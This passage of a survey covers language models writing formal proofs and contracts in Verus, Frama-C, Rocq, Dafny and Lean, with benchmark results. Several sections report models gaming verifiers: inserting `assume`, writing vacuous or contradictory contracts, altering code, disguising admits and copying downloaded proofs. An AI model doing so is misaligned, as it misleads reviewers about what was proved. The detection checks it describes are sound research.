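| Project | Tasks | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
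|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anvil, lemma library | 104 | 48% | 79% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Anvil, Kubernetes controller | 63 | 19% | 32% | 24% | 37% | 83% |
| IronKV, key-value store | 118 | 35% | 44% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| Memory allocator | 89 | 62% | 72% | 75% | 90% | 94% |
| Node Replication, shared data structures | 29 | 72% | 83% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| NRKernel, page table | 204 | 30% | 48% | 55% | 74% | 91% |
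| Atmosphere, operating system | 157 | 37% | 45% | 62% | 83% | 93% |
| Storage system | 63 | 49% | 62% | 70% | 78% | 97% |
| Vest, parsing library | 22 | 68% | 73% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

Every model did worst on the Kubernetes controller, whose tasks average 4,016 lines. Many of its proofs need an *inductive invariant*, a property that each step of the system preserves. A true property can fail to be inductive on its own, as `k >= 0` did in the Frama-C loop until the clause `k >= n - j` was added. Sonnet 4.5 often failed to find the stronger property that the proof needed.

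The storage system was difficult because Sonnet 4.5 could not work out what one Rust macro produced. The macro generates functions that describe the size and alignment of the system's data. NRKernel hides some definitions from other modules and provides lemmas about them instead. Sonnet 4.5 often concluded that a proof was impossible without the hidden definitions, although the lemmas were sufficient. Other failures were random, since about 10% of the failed tasks in these three projects succeeded on a second run.

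Opus 4.5 largely overcame these obstacles, proving 83% of the controller tasks, 97% of the storage tasks and 91% of the NRKernel tasks.

### Memorized proofs and unfinished ones

Seven of the eight systems were public before the experiments, so the models might have seen their proofs in training. The eighth, Atmosphere, allows a check for this because its code went online in November 2025, after the four models in the original study were released. Sonnet 4.5 proved 83% of the Atmosphere tasks, about the same as its overall rate. The proofs that Yang and colleagues sampled from each project also differed from the human ones. Sonnet 4.5's proofs were longer, with a median of 24 added lines against 9 for the experts, often because they spelled out steps that Verus could find automatically.

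Yang and colleagues also selected 35 proofs that Atmosphere's developers had not finished, and Sonnet 4.5 completed 33 of them. Ten of them were lemmas in one file, which took 12 minutes and cost $11 to prove. The model suggested changes to the statements of five lemmas in that file, and the developers confirmed all five. One lemma stated that a sequence never contains its first element again once that element is removed. This is false for the sequence 1, 1, so the model added the condition that the sequence has no duplicates.

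The developers had already written partial proofs for 17 of the unfinished functions. Sonnet 4.5 completed the proofs of 16 of these functions when it could build on the developers' work, but only 6 when it started from scratch.

### Finding lemmas in a repository

Yang and colleagues also ran a few trials in the original projects, without collecting the definitions into one file. Sonnet 4.5 proved all three tasks from IronKV, at 2.2 times the usual cost. It proved one of two tasks from Atmosphere. The other attempt ran for an hour and cost more than $40 before it reached a usage limit.

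KVerus does this collecting automatically for each proof. It builds a graph that links each function, type or lemma in the project to the definitions it relies on. Starting from the function to be proved, it follows these links for up to three steps and adds the definitions it finds to the prompt.

This finds the definitions that the contract mentions, but it can miss useful lemmas. One lemma in CortenMM concerns the path that an address range takes through the page table, the tree that maps a program's addresses to physical memory. The proof that every node on the path is valid required existing lemmas about the tree's depth and the validity of its nodes. Many project lemmas have no comments, so KVerus has a model describe each one in ordinary language and store the description. The model then summarizes what the new proof requires, and KVerus retrieves lemmas with matching descriptions.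 After a failed attempt, it also looks up relevant passages in Verus's documentation.

Liu and colleagues tested KVerus with Claude Sonnet 4 on three collections in which proofs depend on several files. In results from May 2026, KVerus proved 183 of 359 tasks (51.0%), counting a task as proved if any of three runs succeeded. The baseline used the same model with Verus's error messages but none of KVerus's three sources of information.

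| Collection | Tasks | Baseline | KVerus | Without code context | Without lemma retrieval | Without Verus documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathSpec-Bench | 104 | 10 | 81 | 42 | 63 | 75 |
| Memory allocator | 89 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 51 | 2 |
| CortenMM | 166 | 5 | 52 | 10 | 7 | 22 |
| All | 359 | 16 | 183 | 102 | 121 | 99 |

MathSpec-Bench consists of mathematics translated from Lean, another proof language. On the two actual systems, CortenMM and the memory allocator, KVerus proved 102 of 255 tasks, or 40%. Liu and colleagues conclude that code context and lemma retrieval matter most for large projects. That holds for MathSpec-Bench and CortenMM, but on the memory allocator neither made a difference, and almost all of the benefit came from the documentation.

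The baseline was also weak because it could not search the project as a coding agent can. Sonnet 4, working as a free agent, proved 75% of VeruSAGE's 89 memory-allocator tasks in one run, compared with 56% for KVerus in three runs. This suggests that a free agent would be a stronger baseline, but it does not settle which system is better, because VeruSAGE had already gathered the definitions for each task.

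The documentation also helps when Verus changes. Between the releases of March and August 2025, Verus began to require explicit proofs that loops terminate. On 313 small programs, AutoVerus's successes fell from 234 to 178, while KVerus's fell from 254 to 251. Changes to Verus can still affect KVerus, which proved only 217 of the programs with a release from June.

### The human work left in CortenMM

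KVerus also produced proofs that CortenMM's developers accepted into the project. The proofs cover 23 previously unverified functions and contain 1,387 lines, or 21.0% of the module's proof code. Most of these functions are used only in the proof and do not run.

| What the proofs concern | Functions | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| The tree that models the page table | 9 | 332 |
| Steps of the system's state machine | 12 | 1,019 |
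| Executable code | 2 | 36 |

People had written the code, the contracts and the state machine. They also reviewed every generated proof and had to correct specifications. KVerus proved that 10 of 15 state-machine steps preserved the invariants, and Liu and colleagues traced the five failures to errors in the specification.

In one of these steps, a process that is locking part of the page table skips an empty branch. The specification did not require the process to still be inside that part, so the step could move it past the end. The specification also allowed the process to skip the root of that part. After KVerus failed repeatedly, an expert added the two missing conditions.

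Some correct proofs needed tidying. KVerus generated more than 100 lines to prove that the invariants hold in the initial state, and an expert later proved it in 34. Liu and colleagues don't report how many hours people spent on review and repair, so the labor saved is unknown.

### Proofs without the helper lemmas

Retrieval only helps if somebody has already proved the right lemma. Yang and colleagues later removed the helper lemmas from the files for the 460 VeruSAGE tasks whose human proofs use them. Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 71% to 57%. Opus 4.5's fell only from 92% to 87%, but its average cost rose to $52 per task. On the Kubernetes controller, Opus 4.5 proved 41% of the tasks at $96 per task.

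*SeVerus* starts with a target, a theorem or function that no other proof in the project depends on, and gradually removes lemmas to create a series of levels. At the first level, the agent has to prove one missing lemma, and by the last it has to prove the target with none of the original supporting lemmas. Five of the six projects are also in VeruSAGE-Bench, but in *SeVerus* the agent works in the whole repository.

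In November 2026, GPT-6 Sol solved the last level for 52 of 60 sampled targets but reliably solved only 35% of all levels. The figures differ because a few huge theorems contain most of the levels. In Anvil, Sol solved nine of ten targets completely. The tenth states that four Kubernetes controllers sharing a cluster are safe and eventually reach a stable state. It has 894 of the sample's 981 Anvil levels, and Sol reliably got only as far as level 23.

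The $5 limit per attempt may have lowered Sol's score on the longest proofs. GPT-6 Luna also scored 35%, at about a fifth of the total cost. In a separate test on the longest series from each project, Luna never reached the limit, so its failures there had other causes.

In an early trial, Sol downloaded the original repositories and copied their proofs in 11 attempts. *SeVerus* discarded that trial and blocked internet access in later runs. Sol's successful proofs in those runs restated only 11% of the hidden lemmas on average, which suggests that it mostly found its own proofs rather than recalling the published ones.

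### Proofs about concurrent code

VeruSAGE-Bench leaves out most of Verus's features for low-level concurrency, where several threads work on the same memory at once. If two threads each add one to a shared counter, a proof that the result is 2 must record in ghost code which threads have finished. The invariant is that the counter equals the number of finished threads.

| Moment | Thread A finished | Thread B finished | Counter |
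|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | No | No | 0 |
| After A's addition | Yes | No | 1 |
| After B's addition | Yes | Yes | 2 |

Each addition is an *atomic operation*, meaning no other thread can observe it half done. The ghost record has to change in the same step. Otherwise, the counter would briefly be 1 while neither thread was recorded as finished, and the invariant would be false.

In *VerusWeave*, Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the Verus proofs in four open-source projects and had agents restore them. In 42 of the 75 focused tasks, the agent has to write the ghost code for atomic operations. In the other 33, it has to prove that a step of an abstract state machine preserves the invariants. For 17 modules, Ribeiro and colleagues also made a version with all the selected proofs missing at once.

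In results from November 2026, four coding agents running GPT-5.6 Luna each restored 56 to 64 of the 75 focused proofs, but only 5 to 8 of the 17 full modules. At least one agent succeeded on 68 of the focused tasks, and the other seven all involved atomic operations. The agents lost track of arithmetic bounds, failed to apply existing lemmas or responded unproductively to Verus's errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then solved five of the seven remaining focused tasks, but only one of the seven full modules that no earlier agent had restored.

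Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that coordinating several repairs is harder than making them one at a time. But much of the gap could arise because each module needs two to eight repairs, all of which must succeed. If every repair succeeded independently 80% of the time, an agent would complete about seven of the 17 modules, within the range they observed. Agents also had the same 20 minutes for a full module as for a single repair.

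## Programs that pass the verifier without meeting the intent

A verifier can prove every obligation for a program that does not do what its author wanted. This can happen with a sorting function if the postcondition allows wrong results, no call can satisfy the precondition, or the tool has accepted a statement without proof.

### Hollow proofs of a sorting function

The earlier contract for `sort` required only that the output be in ascending order. This function meets it:

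```c
/*@ requires n >= 0;
    requires \valid(a + (0 .. n-1));
    assigns a[0 .. n-1];
    ensures \forall integer p, q; 0 <= p <= q < n ==> a[p] <= a[q];
*/
void sort(int *a, int n) {
  /*@ loop invariant 0 <= i <= n;
      loop invariant \forall integer k; 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] == 0;
      loop assigns i, a[0 .. n-1];
      loop variant n - i;
  */
  for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = 0;
}
```

It turns 3, 1, 2 into 0, 0, 0, which is in ascending order. The contract also has to relate the output to the input. Requiring every output element to occur somewhere in the input would not be enough, because 1, 1, 1 would still pass. Each value has to occur equally often before and after the call. If the logic function `count(a, n, v)` returns how often `v` occurs among the first `n` elements, the missing clause is:

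```c
ensures \forall integer v; count(a, n, v) == \old(count(a, n, v));
```

Even this stronger postcondition is worthless if the precondition contradicts itself. Suppose a model decides that the elements should all be different and writes:

```c
requires n > 0;
requires \forall integer p, q;
  0 <= p < n && 0 <= q < n ==> a[p] != a[q];
```

The model omitted the condition `p != q`. When `p` and `q` are both 0, the clause requires `a[0]` to differ from itself, so no array satisfies the precondition. A contract applies only to calls that satisfy its precondition, so every postcondition holds for this function, even if its body is empty.

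*No Smoke without Fire* (Blanchard, Correnson and colleagues, 2024) gives a smaller example for Frama-C. A function's precondition requires its argument to be both negative and positive, and its postcondition requires the result to be 42, but the body returns the argument. WP reports all three goals as proved. Verifying a caller would expose the contradiction in the precondition, but library functions and benchmark exercises often have no verified caller.

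A model can pass the verifier by assuming what it should prove. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* shows a model-written proof for a Verus function that should return true if every number in a list is below a threshold. The loop returns false at the first number that is too large. Instead of writing a loop invariant, the model added an `assume` after the loop stating that all the numbers are below the threshold, which Verus accepts without proof. The code is correct, but if the loop started at the second number, the function would return true for the list [5] and the threshold 3, and Verus would still verify the function.

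### Trusted assumptions in each tool

Each tool has its own notation for accepting a statement without proof. In the table, `sorted` and `sort_ok` stand for definitions and statements about the sorting function.

| Tool | Notation | What the tool accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Verus | `assume(sorted(a@));` | The statement, from that line on |
| Verus | `admit();` | The current goal |
| Verus | `#[verifier::external_body]` | A function's contract, without checking its body |
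| Verus | `assume_specification` | A contract for a function defined elsewhere |
| Rocq | `Lemma sort_ok : … Admitted.` | A lemma without a finished proof |
| Rocq | `Axiom sort_ok : …` | The statement, everywhere |
| ACSL | `axiom sort_ok: …;` | The statement, everywhere |
| ACSL | A contract on a function without a body | The postcondition, after every call |
| JML | `//@ assume …;` | The statement, from that line on |

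Trusted assumptions are legitimate when verified code has to call unverified code. Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* uses `swap` from Rust's standard library as an example. A programmer writes a contract stating that `swap` exchanges the values of two variables, and Verus relies on that contract at every call. The liblzma proofs similarly assume that `malloc` and `free` meet their contracts. Assumptions about Rust traits, interfaces that many types can implement, carry more risk because Verus assumes that every implementation satisfies the contract, including those not yet written.

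A wrong contract for an external function can make false statements provable. In an example from Blanchard and colleagues, the contract of a function `incr` specifies that it increases a number in memory by one, but its `assigns \nothing` clause specifies that memory stays unchanged. Together, the two clauses imply that the number equals itself plus one, so WP proves that a program that calls `incr` on 0 returns 42.

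OpenJML's *Assume Statements* also allows assumptions for facts that are too hard for the solver to prove, such as theorems about multiplication or division. A programmer can use an assumption as a placeholder for earlier code while working on a later part of the proof, but should prove the assumption afterward.

Unverified callers can also undermine a proof by violating a precondition, as with `absolute`. The recommended fix in Verus is a wrapper that checks the precondition at run time. The Verus option `-V check-safe-api` reports whether a library is safe to call from unverified code that does not use Rust's `unsafe` features.

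### Doubly linked lists with and without assumptions

*Fewer Assumptions by Design* (Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut, September 2026) describes how trusted assumptions had hidden weak specifications of doubly linked lists in Verus. Each node in such a list refers to the next and previous nodes, so a proof has to show that the links agree in both directions. The long-term goal is to verify eleven Rust implementations against one description of eight operations, and the study covers three of these implementations.

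Antoneac and colleagues worked mostly on a linked list that stores its nodes in an array and uses array indices as links. They first annotated it by hand. Their contracts covered little more than index bounds and basic validity, and the proof used nine `assume` statements and three unproved lemmas, one of which stated that deleting a node shortens the list by one. Verus accepted all 16 functions, although the proof assumed the most important properties of a linked list, such as that every node remains reachable after a change.

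They then had Claude generate a stronger specification for all eight operations, with an invariant of twelve conditions. Over four phases, the number of `assume` statements fell from 75 to 11, and Verus finally reported 45 verified and no errors. The remaining assumptions all connected the chain of links in the array to the mathematical sequence that represents the list. Claude needed a couple of hours of reasoning, and the user had to point out omissions.

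Antoneac and colleagues turned this experience into a *skill*, a reusable set of instructions that an agent loads when needed. The skill contains a workflow, notes on Verus syntax, proof patterns, templates and examples. Every clause must correspond to a requirement in the shared description, and the agent may not weaken a contract to hide a bug. If the code seems wrong, the agent must report a concrete counterexample. It may trust code that Verus handles poorly, such as code with raw pointers, but must document this.

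| List | Agent | `assume` statements | Axioms | Lines | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Array indices | Codex 5.2 | 46 | 0 | 612 | 10 |
| Array indices | Claude 4.6 | 18 | 1 | 1,122 | 20 |
| Array indices, full proof requested | Claude 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 2,259 | 50 |
| Array indices | Claude 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1,539 | 40 |
| Rust standard library | Claude 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 485 | 10 |
| SlotMap library | Claude 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 762 | 10 |

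The last two results are weaker than the two from Claude 4.8, although counting `assume` statements alone would not show the difference. For the standard-library list, Claude 4.6 used axioms for every operation that touches a pointer, so the proof could not reveal a bug in the list's code. The SlotMap result also leaves most or all of the operations that change the list unverified. For the array-based list, Claude 4.6 marked `link`, the function that connects nodes to each other, as `external_body`.

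The two proofs that Claude 4.8 completed without assumptions also differ in the strength of their postconditions. When asked for a full proof, the agent wrote postconditions that specify which nodes are in the list and which are first and last, but not the order in between. An insertion that shuffled the middle nodes could satisfy them. In the other run, the agent recorded the order in ghost code and specified the exact sequence after each operation.

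These six runs cannot show how much the skill helped, because the same agents were not also run without it, each configuration ran only once, and Claude 4.8 used a higher effort setting and took more time than the other agents.

### How often verified programs have weak specifications

Misu and colleagues compared nearly 15,000 verified JML specifications, most of them from models no newer than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only 35.6% both accepted at least three-quarters of the correct results tested and rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. In 1,888 cases, the output was the original program without any JML. This was true of all 255 methods that one combination of model and prompt "verified".

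In another 840 cases (5.6%), the model had changed the code, usually the method body. OpenJML had then proved something about a different program.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could turn 581 Codeforces problem statements into Verus preconditions and postconditions. The table shows the results from May 2026.

| Model | Accepted all valid inputs and correct outputs | Also rejected all invalid inputs and wrong outputs |
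|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

With GPT-5.3 Codex, almost one in five specifications accepted everything they should but also something they should have rejected. Not all of these would let a wrong program pass, because a precondition that admits invalid inputs usually makes a proof harder. But a postcondition that admits wrong outputs can hide a bug.

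Difficulty with the programming problems does not explain most of the failures. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote wrong specifications for 187 problems, then solved 153 of them in Python.

Specifications supplied to the model can also be weak. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) had models write verified programs to meet specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. In a random sample of the successful programs, they found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had badly translated ones. Many of the Verus specifications were weak because language models had translated them from other languages.

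Tests of the finished programs provide another estimate. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to write specifications and verified programs in Dafny, which they then translated into Rust. On two sets of problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs failed hidden tests. Wrong specifications are the likely cause, but errors in the translation or the tests could also cause failures.

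Vempaty and colleagues also reproduced an older Dafny method with the same model. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the model's programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The example in the prompt had none either, so this result reflects the method more than the model's ability.

### What each check finds and misses

The table applies five automatic checks to the problems with the sorting function.

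| Check | Postcondition allows all zeros | Precondition is contradictory | Proof uses `assume` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning keywords | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it unless disguised |
| Freezing code and contract | Prevents later weakening only | Prevents later changes only | Misses it |
| Listing a theorem's assumptions | Misses it | Misses it | Finds the equivalent in Rocq |
| Testing the precondition | Misses it | Finds it if the solver can | Finds some contradictory assumptions |
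| Running known inputs and outputs | Finds it if a test covers it | Finds it with any valid input | Misses it |

A check that bans keywords such as `admit` and `assume` must also catch disguised uses of them. *TLA-Verus* (2026) lists several disguises that its check catches, such as importing `admit` under the name `shh` or putting `assume(false)` inside a macro with a harmless name. A check must also tolerate assumptions that were already in the project, so *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* compares the keywords in the model's output with those in the original program.

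Freezing the contract stops a model from changing the task. Bursuc and colleagues insert the model's text into gaps in a fixed file. They anticipated that a model might open a comment in one gap and close it in another, which would comment out the contract between them, but no model did so. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* lets the model repair the code and loop annotations but not the JML contract. But freezing a contract also preserves any mistakes already in it.

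An agent may also prove one implementation correct and have another one run. Lean lets a programmer attach a different implementation to a function, so an agent could define `sort` as a copy of the specification's answer, prove that version correct and attach an unproved algorithm to run in its place. *Vero* (2026), a test of agents that build verified software in Lean, restores all protected declarations before grading and checks separately for this substitution.

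For Rocq, *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) recompiles each proof in a clean directory, runs the command `Print Assumptions` and compares the result with a list of permitted axioms. It also forbids new imports, because they can hide changed definitions. `Print Assumptions` does not list preconditions, because they are part of the theorem. A theorem can therefore depend on no axioms and still have a precondition that no input satisfies, such as one requiring an array's first element to differ from itself.

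WP's *smoke tests* check for such contradictions by trying to prove `\false` at the start of a function and at other chosen points. If the solver succeeds at one of these points, no execution that satisfies the annotations can reach it, and WP issues a warning. OpenJML has a similar feasibility check, which is off by default.

A precondition may be unsatisfiable even if there is no warning. In the example with distinct elements, the solver finds the contradiction only if it tries the same index for `p` and `q`. If the precondition had `n >= 0` instead of `n > 0`, an empty array would satisfy it, so the test at the start of the function would find no contradiction even though the contract would cover only empty arrays.

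Running the specification on known cases can reveal both problems. Agarwal and colleagues use four kinds of tests, which for `sort` could be:

- The precondition should accept the array 3, 1, 2.
- The precondition should reject a negative length.
- The postcondition should accept the output 1, 2, 3.
- The postcondition should reject the output 0, 0, 0.

Verus specifications are normally not executable, so Agarwal and colleagues extended a Verus feature that translates them into Rust. The evaluator first tries to prove the expected answer with Verus and runs the translated specification if the proof fails. Many of the tests come from "hacks", inputs that competitors wrote to break each other's programs.

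The result depends on the choice of tests. A postcondition that requires every output element to occur in the input would reject 0, 0, 0 and pass all four tests above, but it would accept 1, 1, 1. The JML method of Misu and colleagues also cannot represent in-place changes to an array, so it would give a correct contract for a function that sorts in place too low a score.

Language models cannot yet reliably replace human reviewers. When GPT-5.3 Codex reviewed 191 of its own specifications that had failed the tests, it judged 49 correct. People also disagree and make mistakes. Two doctoral students who rated 100 specifications for Misu and colleagues agreed well but not perfectly on which were adequate. Two people had also overlooked the range check that allowed four rows on a Tic-Tac-Toe board.

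Reviewers can leave the proof steps to the verifier and concentrate on the contract, the definitions it uses and the trusted assumptions. HAMR's documentation recommends checking the contract against concrete cases and testing any code marked `external_body`, which no proof covers. For `sort`, a reviewer can find the missing clause by asking whether 0, 0, 0 would be an acceptable output.

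## How results differ between verifiers

The nine main cases differ in what the models had to write and in what counted as success.

| Case | Code | Contract | Proof or annotations | Checker | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ for JML | People | CodeT5+ | None | OpenJML, compilation only | Single methods | 95.3% of conditions compiled (October 2024) |
| SpecGen | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo and mutation | OpenJML | Short programs | 279 of 385 programs (2024) |
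| AutoSpec | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Frama-C | Short programs | 199 of 251 programs (2024); 234 of 257 for AutoSpec+ with five newer models (July 2026) |
| Single-attempt ACSL | People | Three models | The same models | Frama-C | Short files | 81% to 95% of goals in countable files (2026) |
| SynVer | GPT-5 mini | People | GPT-5 mini and SepAuto | Rocq with VST | 10 lines per function | 34 of 48 programs (2025) |
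| liblzma | People | People | Claude Code agents | Rocq with VST | Up to 338 lines per function | All 27 functions (August 2026) |
| Accord | People | Agents, mostly with GLM-5.3-Flash | The same agents | Rocq with VST | 6,626 lines in total | Memory safety for all 259 functions (November 2026) |
| AutoVerus | People | People | GPT-4o | Verus | 32 lines per task | 137 of 150 tasks (2025) |
| VeruSAGE | People | People | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verus | 947 lines per task | 94% of 849 tasks (after December 2025) |

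### Why the nine results cannot be ranked

The reported success rates measure different things. Suppose a model annotates ten files and Frama-C proves nine out of ten goals in each. A study that averages the share of goals proved would report 90%, while one that counts only fully verified files would report 0%. If the model also writes the contract, it can raise its score by writing a weaker one, which leaves less to prove.

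The perfect results for liblzma and Accord describe finished projects, in which agents kept working until every chosen function had a proof, so they are not success rates. Results also depend on the choice of code. Shlyakhtun and colleagues chose liblzma after rejecting SQLite, Lua and Brotli, which were too large or relied on C features that VST does not support. AutoVerus, by contrast, left the easiest tasks out of its evaluation.

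### The vericoding benchmark

Verifiers can be compared more fairly by testing the same models on similar tasks in several languages. In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues tested models this way on *vericoding*, their name for writing a program and its proof from a formal specification. They used Dafny and Verus, which rely on SMT solvers, and Lean, a proof assistant like Rocq. Nine models each had five attempts at each task, or ten for the Bignum tasks, and received error messages after each failure.

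In the table, a task counts as solved if at least one of the nine models solved it.

| Source | Tasks in Dafny, Verus, Lean | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, programming problems | 677, 536, 675 | 83.0% | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| NumpyTriple, array functions | 603, 581, 603 | 77.9% | 55.8% | 7.6% |
| DafnyBench | 443, 440, 440 | 71.9% | 34.8% | 34.1% |
| VerifiedCogen | 172, 172, 172 | 95.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
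| HumanEval | 162, 161, 161 | 93.2% | 26.1% | 8.1% |
| Verina | 157, 156, 189 | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |
| Bignum, arithmetic on large numbers | 62, 62, 62 | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |
| NumpySimple, array functions | 58, 58, 59 | 75.9% | 37.9% | 52.5% |
| All | 2,334, 2,166, 2,361 | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

The best single model for each verifier solved considerably fewer tasks than the nine models combined. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 67.5% of the Dafny tasks, and GPT-5 solved 30.9% of the Verus tasks and 17.9% of the Lean tasks.

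Dafny had the highest rate on every source, but the order of Verus and Lean varied. Much of Lean's overall deficit comes from NumpyTriple, whose Lean tasks use a proof feature that was new at the time. Without that source, the rates would be about 40% for Verus and 33% for Lean.

The task sets match only roughly. Most sources began in one language, and models translated the specifications into the others. For example, one Bignum task is to add two binary numbers. The Lean version stores the digits as unbounded integers in a list, whereas the Verus version stores them as 8-bit integers in a vector, so a Verus proof may also have to rule out overflow. Some translations also weakened the specification, which can make a task easier. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) therefore retested only 423 of the Lean tasks, from Bignum, VerifiedCogen and Verina. It left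 out the other sources because their specifications were translated automatically from documentation or Python code, or came partly from files collected on GitHub.

Differences between models and agent software can be as large as those between verifiers. On 782 Dafny programs that lacked only their proof annotations, the best success rate rose from 68% with Claude 3 Opus in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1. The Lean results are also out of date. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), an agent with Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 Lean software proof tasks in a set. With GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort, the same system solved all 100 on Codex but only 67 on OpenCode without retrieval.

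### Identical contracts for 77 algorithms

*AlgoVeri* (ICML, 2026) avoids most of the translation problem by giving each of 77 textbook algorithms the same contract in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The model writes the code and the proof, then has up to 15 rounds to repair them. A final check rejects cheating and solutions that replace the requested algorithm with a simpler one.

Gemini 3 Flash, a model from December 2025, solved 40.3% of the tasks in Dafny (31 algorithms), 24.7% in Verus (19) and 7.8% in Lean (6). It did well on sorting and basic data structures in Dafny, but its success rate was close to zero in all three languages on the hardest graph algorithms.

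A search through a sorted array shows where the extra work comes from. The function returns the first position whose element is at least as large as a target, so for the array 1, 4, 4, 9 and the target 4 it returns 1. All three contracts limit the array's length to 2,147,483,647, although Dafny and Lean do not need a limit. The Dafny solution needs only one assertion to show that all later elements are large enough too. The Verus solution also has to convert machine integers to mathematical ones and spell out the argument for each later element. In Lean, the model wrote a recursive function that passes its proof from call to call.

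Gemini's errors followed a different pattern in each language.

| Language | Errors over the repair rounds |
|---|---|
| Dafny | The model soon fixed syntax and type errors, leaving mostly failed proofs |
| Verus | Syntax and type errors persisted through all the rounds |
| Lean | The model cited lemmas that did not exist and often applied real ones incorrectly |

These categories are not fully comparable, because the Lean analysis counts type mismatches as failed proofs. The difficulty with Verus syntax may also come more from the model and its limited tools than from the language. In VeruSAGE, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely left syntax errors when it worked as an agent free to choose its own steps.

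How much error messages helped depended on the model. Gemini's success rate in Dafny nearly tripled over the repair rounds. The open model GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three or four rounds, and it did about as well when it started afresh on each attempt, given the same total number of attempts.

Dafny's unbounded integers and automatic memory management make proofs easier, but the resulting programs may be slow. *AxDafny* (2026) reports on an agent that verified Dafny solutions for 75 of 100 easy competition problems and 52 of 100 medium ones. After translation into Python, only 32 of the easy solutions and 6 of the medium ones passed the original tests. All the others exceeded the time or memory limit, which Dafny had not checked.

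### Separation-logic annotations for VeriFast

Neither benchmark covers C. In June 2026, *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* tested models on 303 C functions from 60 programs (50 from VeriFast's repository and 10 new). VeriFast uses separation logic, as VST does, but uses an SMT solver to reason about data values.

Each function came in three versions. The first described the intended behavior in English, the second had a formal contract, and the third added the details that VeriFast needs, such as limits on integers and records of allocated memory. Pilot tests compared ten models and eight prompts. The prompts varied in whether they gave step-by-step instructions or relevant passages from the VeriFast tutorial, and in whether they included a whole program or one function at a time. The best prompt supplied tutorial passages and one function at a time. The full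 study used this prompt with three models. Each model had one attempt and received no error messages from VeriFast.

| Main difficulty | Functions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrency | 45 | 21.5% | 10.4% | 5.2% |
| Loops | 39 | 21.4% | 9.4% | 3.4% |
| Recursive predicates | 134 | 42.0% | 28.9% | 21.9% |
| Other | 85 | 54.1% | 51.0% | 48.6% |
| All | 303 | 39.7% | 29.8% | 24.5% |

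Overall, 31.4% of the outputs verified. The rate was 24.6% for English descriptions, 29.5% for formal contracts and 39.9% for contracts with the extra details.

The researchers repaired 354 failed outputs by hand and recorded 1,652 errors. Only 6% were logically wrong or insufficient annotations. Another 23% were syntax and type errors, and the remaining 71% were logically acceptable but did not give VeriFast enough guidance to complete the proof. For instance, a predicate may state that a linked list starts at `head`. Before the code reads `head->next`, an `open` annotation has to replace the predicate with its definition, which exposes the first node to VeriFast. A later `close` restores the predicate. Fixing almost half of all errors required changes to `open`, `close` and similar simple annotations.

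VeriFast has an option that adds some of these annotations automatically and would have fixed 39.4% of the errors with `open` and `close`, but the study did not use it. The 31.4% therefore measures models working without automatic annotations or error messages, both of which they could have had.

The models left the behavior of the C code unchanged in 91% of outputs. Their contracts were equivalent to the input in 87% of outputs, stronger in 5%, weaker in 4% and different in some other way in 3%. These figures are less reassuring than they look, because in two of the three versions the model only had to keep a contract it had been given. All but two of the weakened contracts came from English descriptions. The reviewers often disagreed about how to interpret the English, and a stronger contract is not always better.

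### Proof goals and solver timeouts

When a proof step fails in Rocq, an agent can see what remains to be proved. In the proof of `list_length`, the goal left open at `c = c + 1` showed that a limit on the list's length was missing. When a solver times out on the same obligation, the agent gets no explanation for the failure.

*Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (Fang and Xiong, 2026) attributes the outcome of an experiment to this difference. Fang and Xiong had an agent with Claude Opus 4.7 write and verify an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design. For a jump instruction, the agent had to prove, among other properties, that the new address is even and that memory does not change.

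With Rocq, the agent finished within 30 minutes. It wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq, which a tool translated into 2,848 lines of C++, plus 88 unverified lines for input and output. The interpreter passed 265 generated tests and ran for 12 hours on automatically varied inputs without crashing. With Dafny, the agent wrote 2,070 lines in the same time but did not finish the verification. The solver repeatedly timed out, and the agent kept trying new reformulations.

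One run with each tool is weak evidence. If each tool finished half of the time, chance alone would produce this result in a quarter of such comparisons. The agent also wrote its own specifications, so the two proofs may not have been equally difficult. Some of the Rocq properties closely restate the code, which makes them easier to prove. A longer time limit might have changed the result. Dafny can support large proofs, since *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) reports 37 verified algorithms with more than 74,000 lines of Dafny.

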